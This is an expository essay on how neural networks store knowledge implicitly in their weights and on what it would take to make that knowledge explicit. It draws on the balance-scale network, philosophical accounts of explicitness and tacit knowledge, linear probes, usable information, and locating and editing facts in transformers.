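# Implicit knowledge in neural networks and what it would take to make it explicit

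## What a trained network stores

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs by doing arithmetic with a large collection of numbers. Engineers decide the network's layout, and training on examples sets most of the numbers. Whatever the network has learned about faces, English grammar or the game of Go is stored in those numbers. Researchers call this knowledge implicit because it takes effect when the network runs but isn't written as a statement anywhere. Explicit knowledge, such as a law in a physics textbook, is roughly knowledge that someone can read and use as it stands. The questions of how much this difference matters and how to make implicit knowledge explicit took roughly their present form in the 1980s, when psychologists began to train networks on tasks that children learn.

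### Weights, activations and training

A network consists of simple units in layers. Input units hold the numbers that describe a case, output units hold the answer, and one or more layers of hidden units lie between them. Every connection from one unit to another has a weight, a number that may be positive or negative. Each unit multiplies the values it receives by the weights on their connections, adds up the products together with a constant of its own (the bias), and passes the total through a fixed curve:

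*a*ᵢ = *f*(Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ *a*ⱼ + *b*ᵢ)

Here *a*ᵢ is the activation of unit *i*, *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight on the connection from unit *j*, and *b*ᵢ is the bias. A traditional choice for *f* is the logistic curve 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which maps any total to a value between 0 and 1. Activations change with every input, while the weights stay fixed after training. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Connectionism*, all the units compute much the same simple function, so what a network can do must depend mainly on its weights.

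Training usually starts from random weights. The program feeds in an example, compares the output with the desired output and reduces the difference to a single number, the loss. A common loss is the sum of the squared differences over the output units. Calculus then gives the slope of the loss for each weight, that is, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step against its slope,

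*w* ← *w* − η ∂*L*/∂*w*,

where *L* is the loss and η sets the size of the step. Then it does the same with further examples, often hundreds of thousands of times. Backpropagation, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams described in 1986, makes this affordable by working backwards from the output and finding all the slopes in one pass.

When error at the final output is the only guide and all the weights adjust together, the training is end to end. Nobody specifies what the hidden units should compute. Dawson and Zimmerman (2003), in *Interpreting the Internal Structure of a Connectionist Model of the Balance Scale Task*, observe that the researcher dictates the right answers but has very little control over which regularities in the input the network uses to reach them. (A regularity is a general pattern that covers many cases, new ones included, and takes less space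 to state than the list of cases.)

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, pointed out that fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects, whereas the trained network consists of millions of weights. An engineer could inspect every weight and still be unable to explain how the network told a cat from a dog. They argued that the code specifies only how to learn. Most of what the trained network contains comes from the world, and much of the world cannot be compressed into a few rules. Adults know, for example, that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns often hold them and that a famous song has red ones, and no general principle yields these facts. Similarly, three rules are enough for unbeatable tic-tac-toe, but nobody has found a compact set for Go. Tools for looking inside networks have improved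 since 2019, but even with better tools, some of what a network stores may have no short statement to find.

### Features and distributed representation

A feature is a property of the input that a network's activations track, such as "is a French word". The easiest arrangement to understand gives each feature, or each thing, its own unit. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) calls this a local representation and explains the advantages of a distributed one, in which a pattern of activity over many units represents each thing and each unit is part of the patterns for many things.

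In one of their examples, similar patterns over the same units represent chimpanzees and gorillas. Training on the fact that chimpanzees like onions changes the weights on connections from the active units. The gorilla pattern shares many of those units, so the network's output for gorillas also shifts towards liking onions, without any further step. If later examples show that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, the corrections change the weights from the units that all the apes share, and the effect of the onion fact becomes confined to the units specific to chimpanzees. A system with one unit per animal needs an extra mechanism to generalise in this way.

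The drawback is that the fact about chimpanzees has no single location in the network. Hinton and colleagues concluded that one cannot point to where a particular memory lies, because each weight helps to store many patterns. When a pattern is not active, the network holds only the means of recreating it. Hinton and colleagues also noted that a local unit, by contrast, is easy to name and lets the person who built the network know what it stands for.

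Today's large language models use a design called the transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017. The program cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step first mixes into each position some information from other positions, usually only earlier ones, in proportions that the network computes from the current activations. A feed-forward step then runs each position separately through hidden units much like those above. Both steps add their results to the position's list of numbers. At the end, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss in basic training is low when the token that came next had a high probability. These models have billions of weights instead of dozens or thousands, but the same procedure sets them,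 and they store what the model learned in training.

Unlike a trained network, a rule base stores knowledge as a list of separate if-then rules. A small program, the interpreter, checks at each step which rule's condition holds and carries out its instruction. An engineer can read, correct or delete one rule without touching the others. In *Modeling Acquisition of a Torque Rule on the Balance-scale Task*, Dandurand and Shultz (2009) distinguish rule use, in which a system holds a rule and applies it, from rule following, in which a system's behaviour fits the rule because its weights have adapted to a regular environment.

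A neural network has an advantage over a rule base where regularities have exceptions, because a rule base typically has to keep the exceptions in a separate memory. Rumelhart and McClelland's 1986 network for the English past tense, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, learned 460 verbs in a single set of weights. Most were regular, but the network also learned the pattern shared by "send/sent" and "build/built". During training it went through a phase of producing forms like "broked", as children do. Steven Pinker and Alan Prince objected that it did poorly on some new regular verbs, which a rule would have handled correctly.

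### The balance scale

A cleaner case than verbs is a task that Bärbel Inhelder and Jean Piaget devised for children in the 1950s. A beam rests on a fulcrum, with evenly spaced pegs on both sides. The experimenter puts some equal weights on one peg on the left and some on one peg on the right, holds the beam still, and asks which side will go down. The correct rule is that the side with the larger torque, which is weight multiplied by distance from the fulcrum, goes down. If there are three weights at distance 4 on the left and five at distance 2 on the right, the left side goes down, because 12 exceeds 10.

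The psychologist Robert Siegler sorted children's answers to balance-scale problems by which of four rules they fitted. Under Rule I, the child considers only the number of weights on each side. Under Rule II, the child also considers distance, but only when the weights are equal. Under Rule III, the child always considers both, but guesses when they point in opposite directions. Under Rule IV, the child compares torques, multiplying weight by distance on each side. Only a minority of adolescents and adults reach Rule IV. If one side has three weights at distance 4 and the other has five at distance 2, a child using Rule I or II picks the wrong side, and a child using Rule III guesses.

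James McClelland's network of 1989 passed through similar stages without containing any of these rules. McClelland and Jenkins (1991) describe it in full in *Nature, Nurture, and Connections*. It has 20 input units, one for each of the five possible numbers of weights and five possible distances on each side. "Three weights on the left" switches on one unit and "four weights on the left" another, and nothing in the input indicates that four is more than three. The weight units feed two hidden units, the distance units feed two others, and all four feed two output units, one for "left side down" and one for "right side down". The network has 48 connection weights and 6 biases, a total of 54 numbers. If one output exceeds the other by more than 0.333, the answer is that side. Otherwise, the answer is "balance".

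Before training, the network might output 0.48 for left and 0.52 for right when given three weights at distance 4 on the left and five at distance 2 on the right. The targets are 1 and 0, so the squared-error loss is about 0.54, and gradient descent adjusts the connections from the four active input units, the connections into the outputs and the biases. For each round of training, McClelland drew 100 problems from all 625 combinations. He listed problems with equal distances five or ten times as often as the rest because he assumed that children encounter differences in weight more often than differences in distance.

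For roughly the first ten rounds, every answer the network gave was scored as "balance". It then answered by weight alone. Later it began to use distance when the weights were equal, and then also when weight and distance favored different sides, with variable success. Excluding the initial "balance" period, 85% of the network's tests fitted one of Siegler's four rules, compared with about 90% for children.

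The network was small enough for McClelland and Jenkins to inspect its hidden units. By round 20, the activation of one hidden unit rose with the weights on the left and fell with those on the right, so it tracked relative weight, which is not explicit in the input. The distance connections were still close to random. Between rounds 20 and 40, the network continued to score as Rule I on Siegler's 24 questions, but its distance connections were growing, so it stored different things at the two points. When the experimenters started from the connection weights at each point and trained on conflict problems, the round-20 version went back to random answers, while the round-40 version moved up to Rule II after a single pass.

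The designers gave the network some help by sending weight and distance through separate hidden units and by treating "balance" as the midpoint between left and right instead of as its own category. The results are less convincing if either choice is changed.

The network also never mastered the torque rule, and McClelland and Jenkins suspected that people can follow it strictly only by doing explicit arithmetic. A network could follow it without explicit arithmetic, because comparing two products is equivalent to comparing two sums of logarithms. Some set of weights would make even these four hidden units do this, but training did not find it. Testing whether a network has learned the rule takes care, because adding weight and distance gives the right answer on most problems. Weight and distance conflict in 200 of the 625 problems, and Dandurand and Shultz count only 52 that addition gets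 wrong. In one of these, three weights at distance 4 are set against five at distance 2, so both sums are 7 but the products are 12 and 10. They report that networks which recruit new hidden units as they learn have acquired a genuine torque rule, either through long training with enough problems of this type or because the experimenters included a ready-made torque function among the units available for recruitment. Schapiro and McClelland (2009), in *A connectionist model of a continuous developmental transition in the balance scale task*, go further and hold that a network can approximate the behaviour of a rule-based system to any degree of accuracy.

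### What one line allows

If a network can give the same answers as the rule, any advantage of having the rule must come from other uses. Suppose three weights hang at distance 4 on the left, and someone wants to know how many at distance 3 on the right would balance them. Anyone who knows the rule can rearrange it to get 3 × 4 / 3 = 4. McClelland's network can only take a complete problem and produce an answer. One could still run it with each of the five possible numbers of weights and keep whichever came out as "balance", though with a tolerance of a third, more than one number might. This is easy with five candidates but would be hard for a problem with many unknowns.

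The rule applies unchanged to a longer beam, but the network has no input unit for a peg at distance 7, and a new unit would have untrained weights. McClelland and Jenkins thought this input coding was perhaps their model's most serious shortcoming, and they suggested overlapping codes as a remedy. Dandurand and Shultz's networks take distance as a plain number, so they can accept a 7, but examples with distances from 1 to 5 don't determine what the networks should output for it.

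Suppose the beam is uneven, and its heavier left arm adds a torque of 3. The rule needs only one more term to account for this. Three weights at distance 4 on the left now balance five at distance 3 on the right, because 12 plus 3 is 15. None of the 54 numbers in McClelland's network represents the beam's own torque, so the usual way to adapt the network is to train it further on new examples.

A person who knows a rule can also tell it to someone else. The few university students whom Dandurand and Shultz had seen use torque unprompted said they had learned it in science class, and the others began to use it some of the time once they heard the rule. A technician can copy all 54 of a network's weights into a second network with the same wiring and get an exact duplicate, but the weights are useless to a person or to a network with a different layout.

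The comparison slightly overstates the rule's advantage, because all these uses of a line of algebra require a person or program that can read it and knows what to do with it. Annette Karmiloff-Smith, a developmental psychologist, had a related complaint about the balance network. In *Representational Redescription*, McClelland (2021) recalls that after his 1987 talk at Oxford, she told him he had dealt with the implicit part of the problem but left out what mattered more to her, how children later restate what they can already do. He now agrees that standard networks do not explicitly represent or manipulate their own knowledge.

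What must be true of a piece of knowledge for it to count as explicit, and explicit for whom? Could a network contain the torque rule as a single working part even though nobody wrote it there, and how could we distinguish that from a good match on 625 cases? If the rule is there, can an engineer extract it, or can the network be made to state it? And where the knowledge is more like balloons than like beams, does it have any description shorter than the weights?

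## What makes knowledge explicit

Psychologists usually count knowledge as explicit if the person who has it can put it into words. The cognitive scientist David Kirsh challenged this test in a 1990 essay, *When Is Information Explicitly Represented?*, and returned to the subject in 2009. Someone who hears a noise may be able to convey where it came from only by pointing, and a dancer may have to perform a step to explain it, yet both firmly grasp what they are showing. Putting something into words also doesn't guarantee that people grasp it. Most people can't readily extract the meaning of "Police police police police police", a grammatical English sentence which says that police whom other police police themselves police police.

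### The cost of reading

Kirsh proposed instead to judge explicitness by how much work it takes to get at the information. "The cube root of 125" and "5" pick out the same number, but a reader has to calculate before using the longer description. On this view, computation makes implicit information explicit. Explicitness therefore comes in degrees and depends on the reader. The fifth root of 3125 is also 5, and so is the seventeenth root of 762,939,453,125, which takes most people far longer to find. Someone who has memorised the powers of 5 can give both answers immediately.

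Printed words are the usual model of explicit information. A word has a definite location, keeps its meaning when it moves to another sentence, means something definite, and is available at once to anyone who knows the language. Steiner (2005), in *Mental Explicitness*, reports that Kirsh thought it dubious to ascribe these properties directly to inner states and replaced them with conditions on processing. The system must be able to separate the symbols easily and identify each one trivially. It must also read each symbol in constant time, meaning that the number of steps doesn't grow with the size of the problem, and the symbol must fit within the attention span of whatever reads it. A symbol's explicit content then depends on the processes it sets off in constant time. Taken strictly, the constant-time condition rules out almost every sentence of English, since longer sentences take longer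 to understand. A looser limit is more sensible, though it leaves no sharp boundary between explicit and implicit information.

Requiring only that knowledge take little computation to use also lets in too much. McClelland's balance-scale network answers in a single pass, so its 54 numbers would seem to hold explicit knowledge. The philosopher Andy Clark, whose view Steiner discusses, measured explicitness by how easily knowledge can be used and in how many ways. The network's knowledge is easy to use, but only for turning a complete problem into an answer. Steiner thinks that Clark and Kirsh confuse what a system can do with what is physically in it. For knowledge to be explicit, he requires a distinct structure that carries one content. The structure may share some of its parts with others, but if two contents have exactly the same parts, neither is explicit. Weights that store many facts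 at once fail this condition however quickly the network runs.

Daniel Dennett's 1982 division of representation into explicit, implicit and tacit also depends on what is in the system. *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence* (Spitzer, 2016) presents it with Dennett's examples. An explicit representation is a physical object in the system, such as a stored sentence, that the system can interpret and use. An implicit representation follows logically from explicit ones. A system that stores "Eeyore is a donkey" and "All donkeys have ears" implicitly represents that Eeyore has ears. A pocket calculator represents arithmetic only tacitly. Engineers built its circuits so that its answers conform to arithmetic, and it produces them without looking up "2 + 2 = 4" or consulting a rule of addition.

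A trained network is more like the calculator than the donkey sentences, although it was shaped by training rather than by an engineer. The philosopher Martin Davies reserves "tacit knowledge" for cases in which one inner state causes all the answers that a rule groups together. Dennett's implicit category ignores how much computation it takes to work out what is implied, a weakness that Kirsh's account avoids. For example, the rules of chess logically settle the result of perfect play, but this doesn't help a player who would have to search an astronomical number of positions to find it.

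The psychologists Zoltan Dienes and Josef Perner proposed a graded account in 1999. They count a content as explicit if some internal state has the function of indicating it, and one piece of knowledge can have several parts, of which only some are explicit. For example, the mind of a person who knows that the left side of a beam is heavier might represent just the property, "heavier on the left". It might also represent that the property belongs to the beam in view, that this fact is known and not guessed, and that the knower is oneself. The person can think "I know that the left side is heavier" only if all these parts are represented. The hidden unit that came to track relative weight in McClelland's network represents only the property. Steiner objects that connection weights also have the function of indicating relations in the world, so the definition needs a further condition to exclude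 them.

### Linear readouts

Neuroscientists use "explicit" in a narrower sense that they can test on recordings. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, describe the standard tool, a linear decoder. To find out whether a brain region distinguishes cats from dogs, researchers record its activity while a person looks at pictures, and then fit a weighted sum that should be positive for cats and negative for dogs:

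*s* = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ + *b*

Here the *h*s are the recorded activities, and the researchers choose the *w*s and *b* to fit labelled examples. A single neuron that receives these signals could compute much the same sum, so if the decoder works, the information is available to the next neuron. Researchers who study artificial networks call the same tool a linear probe. It suits artificial networks even better, because each unit starts by computing this kind of sum.

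A decoder with many weights can succeed for uninteresting reasons. Two photographs produce different patterns even in the retina, so a decoder fitted to those photographs will tell them apart in new recordings. Kriegeskorte and Douglas explain that researchers must test the decoder on cats and dogs that were not in the photographs used to fit it to show that a region separates cats from dogs in general.

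The balance scale shows how much depends on format. If the input is four plain numbers, a weight and a distance for each side, no linear readout can tell for every problem whether the left side goes down. Three weights at distance 3 have a torque of 9, which outweighs both one weight at distance 5 and five weights at distance 1, each with a torque of 5. Placing the three weights on the left gives two problems where the left side goes down, and swapping the sides gives two where the right side does. Averaged over either pair of problems, all four input numbers are 3. Any weighted sum of the inputs therefore has the same average over both pairs, so it can't be positive for both "left" problems and negative for both "right" ones.

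McClelland's network had a separate input unit for each possible number of weights and each possible distance on each side, so a linear readout can solve all 625 problems. The readout gives the unit for "three weights on the left" a coefficient of log 3 and the unit for "distance 4 on the left" a coefficient of log 4. The coefficients on the right are the same but negative, so the sum is positive exactly when the left torque is larger. By the neuroscientists' definition, the answer is explicit in the raw input before the network has learned anything. But the logarithms are in the readout, and the input contains one beam's weights and distances in a convenient form but does not contain the torque rule. A successful probe is evidence about what a pattern of activity makes available in each case, but it does not identify the regularity that connects the cases.

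### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned dependence on the reader into a formula. Let *X* be what the reader sees and *Y* what the reader wants to predict. Let *V* be the set of permitted readers, for example all linear ones. Each reader *f* takes *x*, or nothing at all (written ∅), and assigns a probability to every possible value of *Y*. The uncertainty that remains is the average surprise of the best permitted reader:

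*H*ᵥ(*Y*|*X*) = the lowest average of −log₂ *f*[*x*](*y*) that any *f* in *V* can reach

Usable information is the amount by which seeing *X* reduces it:

*I*ᵥ(*X* → *Y*) = *H*ᵥ(*Y*|∅) − *H*ᵥ(*Y*|*X*)

If *Y* is a yes-or-no question with even odds, a reader who has not seen *X* has 1 bit of uncertainty. If the best permitted reader always gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 after seeing *X*, about 0.15 bits of uncertainty remain, so the usable information is about 0.85 bits. When *V* contains every possible function, the formula gives Shannon's mutual information, the standard measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.

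Processing *X* can't raise mutual information, because anything worked out from *X* was already fixed by *X*. It can raise usable information by doing work that the permitted readers can't do. Xu and colleagues give the example of a message encrypted with the RSA cipher. With unlimited computation, anyone who has the public key could convert the plain text into the encrypted text or back, so the two have the same mutual information with whatever the message is about. But the encrypted text has almost no usable information for ordinary language-processing programs until it is decrypted. Similarly, converting the balance scale's four plain numbers into one unit per possible value adds no information, since anyone can convert them back, but it gives linear readers more usable information. *Data Checklist* (2024) makes the general point that such a transformation only makes existing information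 more usable.

This also suggests that a network's layers make the information needed for its output easier to extract. In *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training*, Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (2020) estimated usable information by training a small decoder network on one layer's activations and subtracting its loss on test data from the initial uncertainty. The decoder does similar arithmetic to the later layers, so its success indicates what they could extract. In one task, a network received the proportions of red and green squares on a checkerboard and the colours of a left and a right target, and had to choose the target that matched the dominant colour. After training, the last layer of a small network held 1 bit of usable information about the correct target's direction and almost none about its colour. The network needs the colour to work out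 the direction, but the colour is no longer needed by the last layer.

### Carrying, holding and using information

Philosophers and engineers may be making different claims when they call something a representation. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) sort these claims into three levels. At the lowest level, an internal state carries information about something if the two are statistically related. At the next level, the information is relevant to the system's goals or in a format that a later stage could process. At the highest, the system uses the state, which has a causal effect on later processing or behaviour. The retina's output carries information about which object is in view, but a linear readout can't recover it until later stages of the visual system have reformatted it. Experimenters have to intervene to establish that a system uses a state. In one well-known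 case, altering activity in a motion-sensitive area of monkeys' brains changed their judgements about which way a field of dots was moving. Baker and colleagues treat the levels as suited to different questions and don't consider the higher ones more correct.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses a street map to draw a similar distinction. The map carries information about the streets even if its owner can use it only to soak up spilled milk, but that owner can't exploit the information. For Yetman, a state counts as a representation if it carries information the system can exploit, exploiting that information supports robust behaviour, and the state is part of the mechanism behind that behaviour. The system need not be able to report the information.

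Whether a format is usable depends on who or what is going to use it, and a language model has at least three kinds of user:

- **The later layers** of the network can use whatever their own arithmetic extracts from the activations they receive.
- **The model as a speaker** can use what it can put into its output when someone asks.
- **An outside inspector**, who may be a person or a program, can examine all the weights and activations with any tool that is affordable.

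These users don't always have access to the same information. People with blindsight, a result of damage to the visual cortex, report seeing nothing in part of their visual field but can often tell whether something is there. The information affects their choices but not what they report seeing, and the same could happen in a language model.

An inspector may miss information that later layers can easily use. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on a transformer trained on move records of the board game Othello. Linear probes reached only 62–75% accuracy at telling black pieces from white ones, but 99% at telling the pieces of the player to move from the opponent's. Knowing whose turn it is lets one translate between the two descriptions, but the translation reverses with every change of turn, so a single weighted sum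 can't perform it. The survey also lists features with other shapes, such as days of the week arranged in a circle. A failed linear probe may therefore mean only that the inspector looked for the wrong feature or assumed the wrong format.

### A working definition and four tests

The definition of explicit knowledge that best fits these cases is knowledge that a system keeps in separate units which a specified user can read and use directly. The user may be a person, a program or the system itself. "Directly" means in a few steps, with the number of steps hardly growing as more knowledge is stored. For others to reuse a record, it needs more, such as the conditions under which it holds. Implicit knowledge exists only in a model's weights or activations, and someone has to infer it or run the model to benefit from it. This use of "implicit" is broader than Dennett's and covers much of what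 he called tacit. What a probe recovers from activations is better described as linearly decodable than as explicit, since it usually concerns one input and disappears when the model processes the next.

An encrypted database contains everything the original did, in separate records. Its contents are explicit for a program with the key, which can read any record with one decryption however many others there are, but not for an eavesdropper. Baker and colleagues compare an encrypted file to the retina, whose signals the owner's brain can use but a third party with limited computing power cannot.

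A claim that knowledge is explicit has to specify which knowledge, as well as for whom. A complete lookup table for the balance scale would have 625 lines, each with a problem and its answer. Every answer is explicit for both people and programs, and Spitzer says the same of the entries in a lookup-based calculator. The torque rule is not explicit, because no line contains it and a reader would have to infer it from the cases.

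Now suppose that a short program stores the constants 0, 0.693, 1.099, 1.386 and 1.609. For each side, it looks up one constant for the number of weights and one for the distance, then adds them. It reports that the side with the larger total goes down, or "balance" if the totals are equal, and it is right on all 625 problems. Every instruction is explicit for the computer, but that doesn't mean a person can easily use what the program contains. Someone who recognises the constants as the natural logarithms of 1 to 5 will see the torque rule almost immediately, while someone who doesn't may run the program for an hour without finding it. Programmers who obfuscate source code add meaningless names and tangled jumps, which make it harder for people to read without changing the program's output.

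The last test is a variable that a probe finds but the network never uses. An inspector can make an explicit record of the variable by writing down the probe's output, but the record won't explain anything the network does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites several such findings. Researchers can decode the category of a seen object from broad parts of the human visual system, but only some of those parts predict how people categorise it. Language models encode linguistic properties that their training task didn't require, and a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how much the model depends on what the probe finds. Hu and colleagues recommend removing or changing the information and checking whether later computations change as expected. If nothing changes, the result is still hard to interpret, because when researchers disable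 one of a transformer's attention components, others can partly compensate.

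## Tacit knowledge and whether a single fact has its own cause

Suppose a network sorts photographs of cats and dogs perfectly. Its answers fit the rule that pointy ears mean a cat and floppy ears mean a dog. If all the cats also have slit pupils and all the dogs round ones, its answers fit a rule about pupils equally well. Budding's *What Do Large Language Models Know* (2025) uses this example to show how little it takes to conform to a rule. Testing the network on a floppy-eared dog with slit pupils would rule out one of the two rules, but it wouldn't explain why the other fits. In 1970 the philosopher W. V. Quine raised the same problem for Noam Chomsky's claim that speakers have tacit knowledge of grammar. He asked what makes one set of rules the one that guides speakers, if they can't state the rules and several sets describe their sentences equally well.

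### Davies's three constraints

In 1990, Martin Davies answered Quine with an account of tacit knowledge based on causes. In his account, a rule guides a system if one inner mechanism produces all the answers that the rule groups together, a condition he called causal systematicity. The short balance-scale program that stores the logarithms of 1 to 5 meets this condition. If someone changes the constant for 4 from 1.386 to 1.792, the logarithm of 6, the program treats every 4 as a 6 and predicts that two weights at distance 4 will outweigh three at distance 3. The 625-line lookup table gives the same answers as the unaltered program, but changing one of its lines changes only one answer.

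Davies set two further constraints. Semantic description requires that a system's inputs and outputs stand for something. Syntactic structure, which here doesn't refer to grammar, requires inputs of the same kind to share a physical property that engages the same mechanism. Budding illustrates this with a toy network that completes sentences about landmarks with "Paris" or "Berlin". All the sentences about the Eiffel Tower would have to produce a common pattern of activity that engages the one mechanism leading to "Paris".

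Davies thought that networks with distributed representations do not meet this last constraint. Such a network may represent "coffee" by one pattern in "drinking coffee" and a slightly different one in "a cup of coffee". If the coffee inputs have no property in common, nothing guarantees that they engage the same mechanism, and causal systematicity fails too.

Budding replies that an identical pattern isn't necessary. Language models represent words as lists of numbers called embeddings, which are close together for words with similar meanings. This closeness allows the network to process inputs with similar meanings in similar ways. Budding therefore replaces the shared property with closeness, and uses experiments on language models to argue that they also meet the requirement of causal systematicity.

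### Two small networks and the missing belief

Another objection concerns how knowledge is stored. People ordinarily treat beliefs as separate causes. For example, suppose the butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and took the morning train back. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs. Either belief would expose the lie, and common sense assumes that there is a fact about which one he used. *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (Ramsey, Stich and Garon, 1990) calls this view propositional modularity. It holds that beliefs have meanings, that they cause behaviour and other beliefs, and that a person can gain or lose one while keeping the rest.

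Their Network A had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit, and it learned to classify 16 sentences as true or false. Each sentence was a string of ones and zeros, with eight digits for the animal and eight for the property, so "Dogs have fur" was 11000011 00001111. They trained it until the output was above 0.9 for all ten true sentences and below 0.1 for all six false ones. It then gave the right answers for "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which were not in the training set. Network B had the same layout and learned the same sentences plus one more, "Fish have eggs".

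In psychologists' earlier models of memory, each proposition had its own node, so adding a fact meant adding a node. Networks A and B differed in many places, and none of the differences was identifiable as the fact about fish. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the stored information that dogs have fur played a part in a particular answer. They argued that if human memory works like these networks, beliefs do not exist, just as phlogiston does not, but they took no position on whether it does work that way.

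The two networks are weaker evidence than they look. Networks that start from different random weights usually end up different even after training on the same sentences, so comparing A with B may reveal little about how B stores the extra sentence. Also, not every weight contributes to every answer. "Dogs have fur" leaves eight of the 16 input units at zero, so half of the 64 weights into the hidden layer add nothing. But the codes for dogs, cats and fish all begin with two ones, so the weights from those two units contribute to every answer.

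Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, accepts Ramsey and colleagues' description of the networks but disputes their inference that a proposition's representation has no effects if the network has no separate part for it. The inference holds only if a representation needs its own part to have effects, and Ramsey and colleagues give no argument for that. Egan compares the representation to the gene for sickle-cell anaemia, which causes the disease even if the chemical structures that make it up form no natural unit in biochemistry. The example is odd because biochemists understand the sickle-cell mutation unusually well, but the logical point doesn't depend on the choice of gene.

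*Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology* (Forster and Saidel, 1994) offers a concrete network as a counterexample. According to Egan, the network can gain or lose a single representation even though that representation is spread across it. An opponent can reply that a network is truly distributed only if nothing in it acts separately, but this makes the opponent's conclusion true by definition and leaves open whether any network of interest is distributed in that sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also mentions the objection that networks this simple can't explain even short-term memory, so they are a poor guide to what minds lack.

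Andy Clark proposed testing whether a belief caused an action by asking whether the person would have acted without it. Someone who sees a car crash and calls for help would not have called without believing there had been a crash, but would have called without believing that cats have fur. Stich, in *Do True Believers Exist*, responds with the example of Clouseau. Suppose Clouseau relied on his belief about the train. Without it, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and drawn the same conclusion, so the test would wrongly imply that his belief about the train was not the cause.

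Ramsey and colleagues conceded in 1990 that a network might encode propositions separately in some hidden way, and that discovering such a code would seriously undermine their argument. Although they saw no reason to expect one, the concession matters more now than it did then.

### Feed-forward layers as memories

The best candidate for such a code is in the feed-forward steps of transformers. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, rewrote what one of these steps computes, leaving out the biases, as

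output = Σᵢ *f*(**x** · **k**ᵢ) **v**ᵢ

Here **x** is the list of numbers at one position in the text. The key **k**ᵢ is the list of weights into hidden unit *i*, and the value **v**ᵢ is the list of weights out of it. The dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the products. The better **x** matches a key, the more of that unit's value goes into the output.

Take a layer with two hidden units and let *f* replace negative totals with zero. Suppose **x** is (1, 0) at the end of "Eiffel Tower" and (0, 1) at the end of "Brandenburg Gate". The keys are (1, 0) and (0.2, 1). The values are (2, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 0), where the three numbers push the model's answer towards Paris, Berlin and Rome. For the Eiffel Tower the units' activations are 1 and 0.2, and the output is

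1 × (2, 0, 0) + 0.2 × (0, 3, 0) = (2, 0.6, 0),

so Paris wins. For the Brandenburg Gate the activations are 0 and 1, and the output (0, 3, 0) favours Berlin.

If we replace the first value with (0, 0, 2), the output for the Eiffel Tower becomes (0, 0.6, 2), which favours Rome, and the output for the Brandenburg Gate doesn't change. But if the Louvre produces the similar input (0.8, 0), its output changes from (1.6, 0.48, 0) to (0, 0.48, 1.6), which also favours Rome. The more the keys of neighbouring facts differ, the better an edit stays confined to one fact.

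The formula holds for any layer of this shape, trained or not, so it is not evidence that the layer stores facts. That evidence has to come from what the keys respond to and what happens when someone changes the values. Budding reports that Geva and colleagues found keys whose activity correlated with patterns people can recognise, such as television series, ranges of time, or a specific word like "press".

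### Moving the Eiffel Tower

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tried to find and change individual facts in a language model. They gave the model a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and corrupted its activations until it no longer predicted "Paris". Then they restored the original activations piece by piece to see which brought the answer back. This method, causal tracing, pointed to feed-forward steps in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject ("Tower").

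Their editing method, ROME, treats the whole pattern of hidden activations at that token as the key, **k***, and the layer's output as the value. If *W* is the matrix of weights out of the hidden units and **v*** is an output that makes the model answer "Rome", the new matrix is

*W*′ = *W* + (**v*** − *W***k***) **u**ᵀ

The correction uses a list **u** whose product with **k*** is 1 and whose products with other facts' keys are as small as possible. Multiplying out gives *W*′**k*** = **v***, so the tower's key now produces the new value. The correction can change nearly every number in the matrix, but it has little effect on inputs whose keys differ enough from the tower's.

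After an edit of this kind, the model continued other prompts as if the tower stood in its new city, including when it named landmarks on the way there. In the main test, on GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, the new answer became more probable than the old one for about 96% of rewordings. For related subjects that should have kept the old answer, that answer was more probable than the new one about 75% of the time, compared with 78% before any edit. Budding takes such results as preliminary evidence that one mechanism is used for all wordings of a fact, as causal systematicity requires.

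Editing worked less well in later tests. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, found that many evaluations had inflated success rates by feeding the model the correct answer's earlier tokens while testing the later ones. When edited models had to produce whole answers unaided, the success rate fell from about 96% to 38.5%.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that edits worked about as well in layers that causal tracing had not singled out, and that the tracing results barely helped predict which layer would be best to edit. This is less surprising given that all the layers add to the same list of numbers. An edit in one layer can introduce "Rome" even if another layer still supplies "Paris", as long as the new contribution outweighs the old. A successful edit to a layer therefore doesn't establish that the old answer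 came from that layer.

The success with rewordings most directly shows that different sentences reach the edited layer with similar keys. In some cases this is guaranteed, because a token's activations usually depend only on that token and earlier ones. All prompts that open with "The Eiffel Tower" then produce the same activations at "Tower", whatever follows, so a question about the tower's height and one about its city can begin with exactly the same key. The layer's output at that point therefore relates to the tower in general, and later steps have to select the property in question. ROME's calculation of **v*** includes a term meant to keep the subject's other properties from changing.

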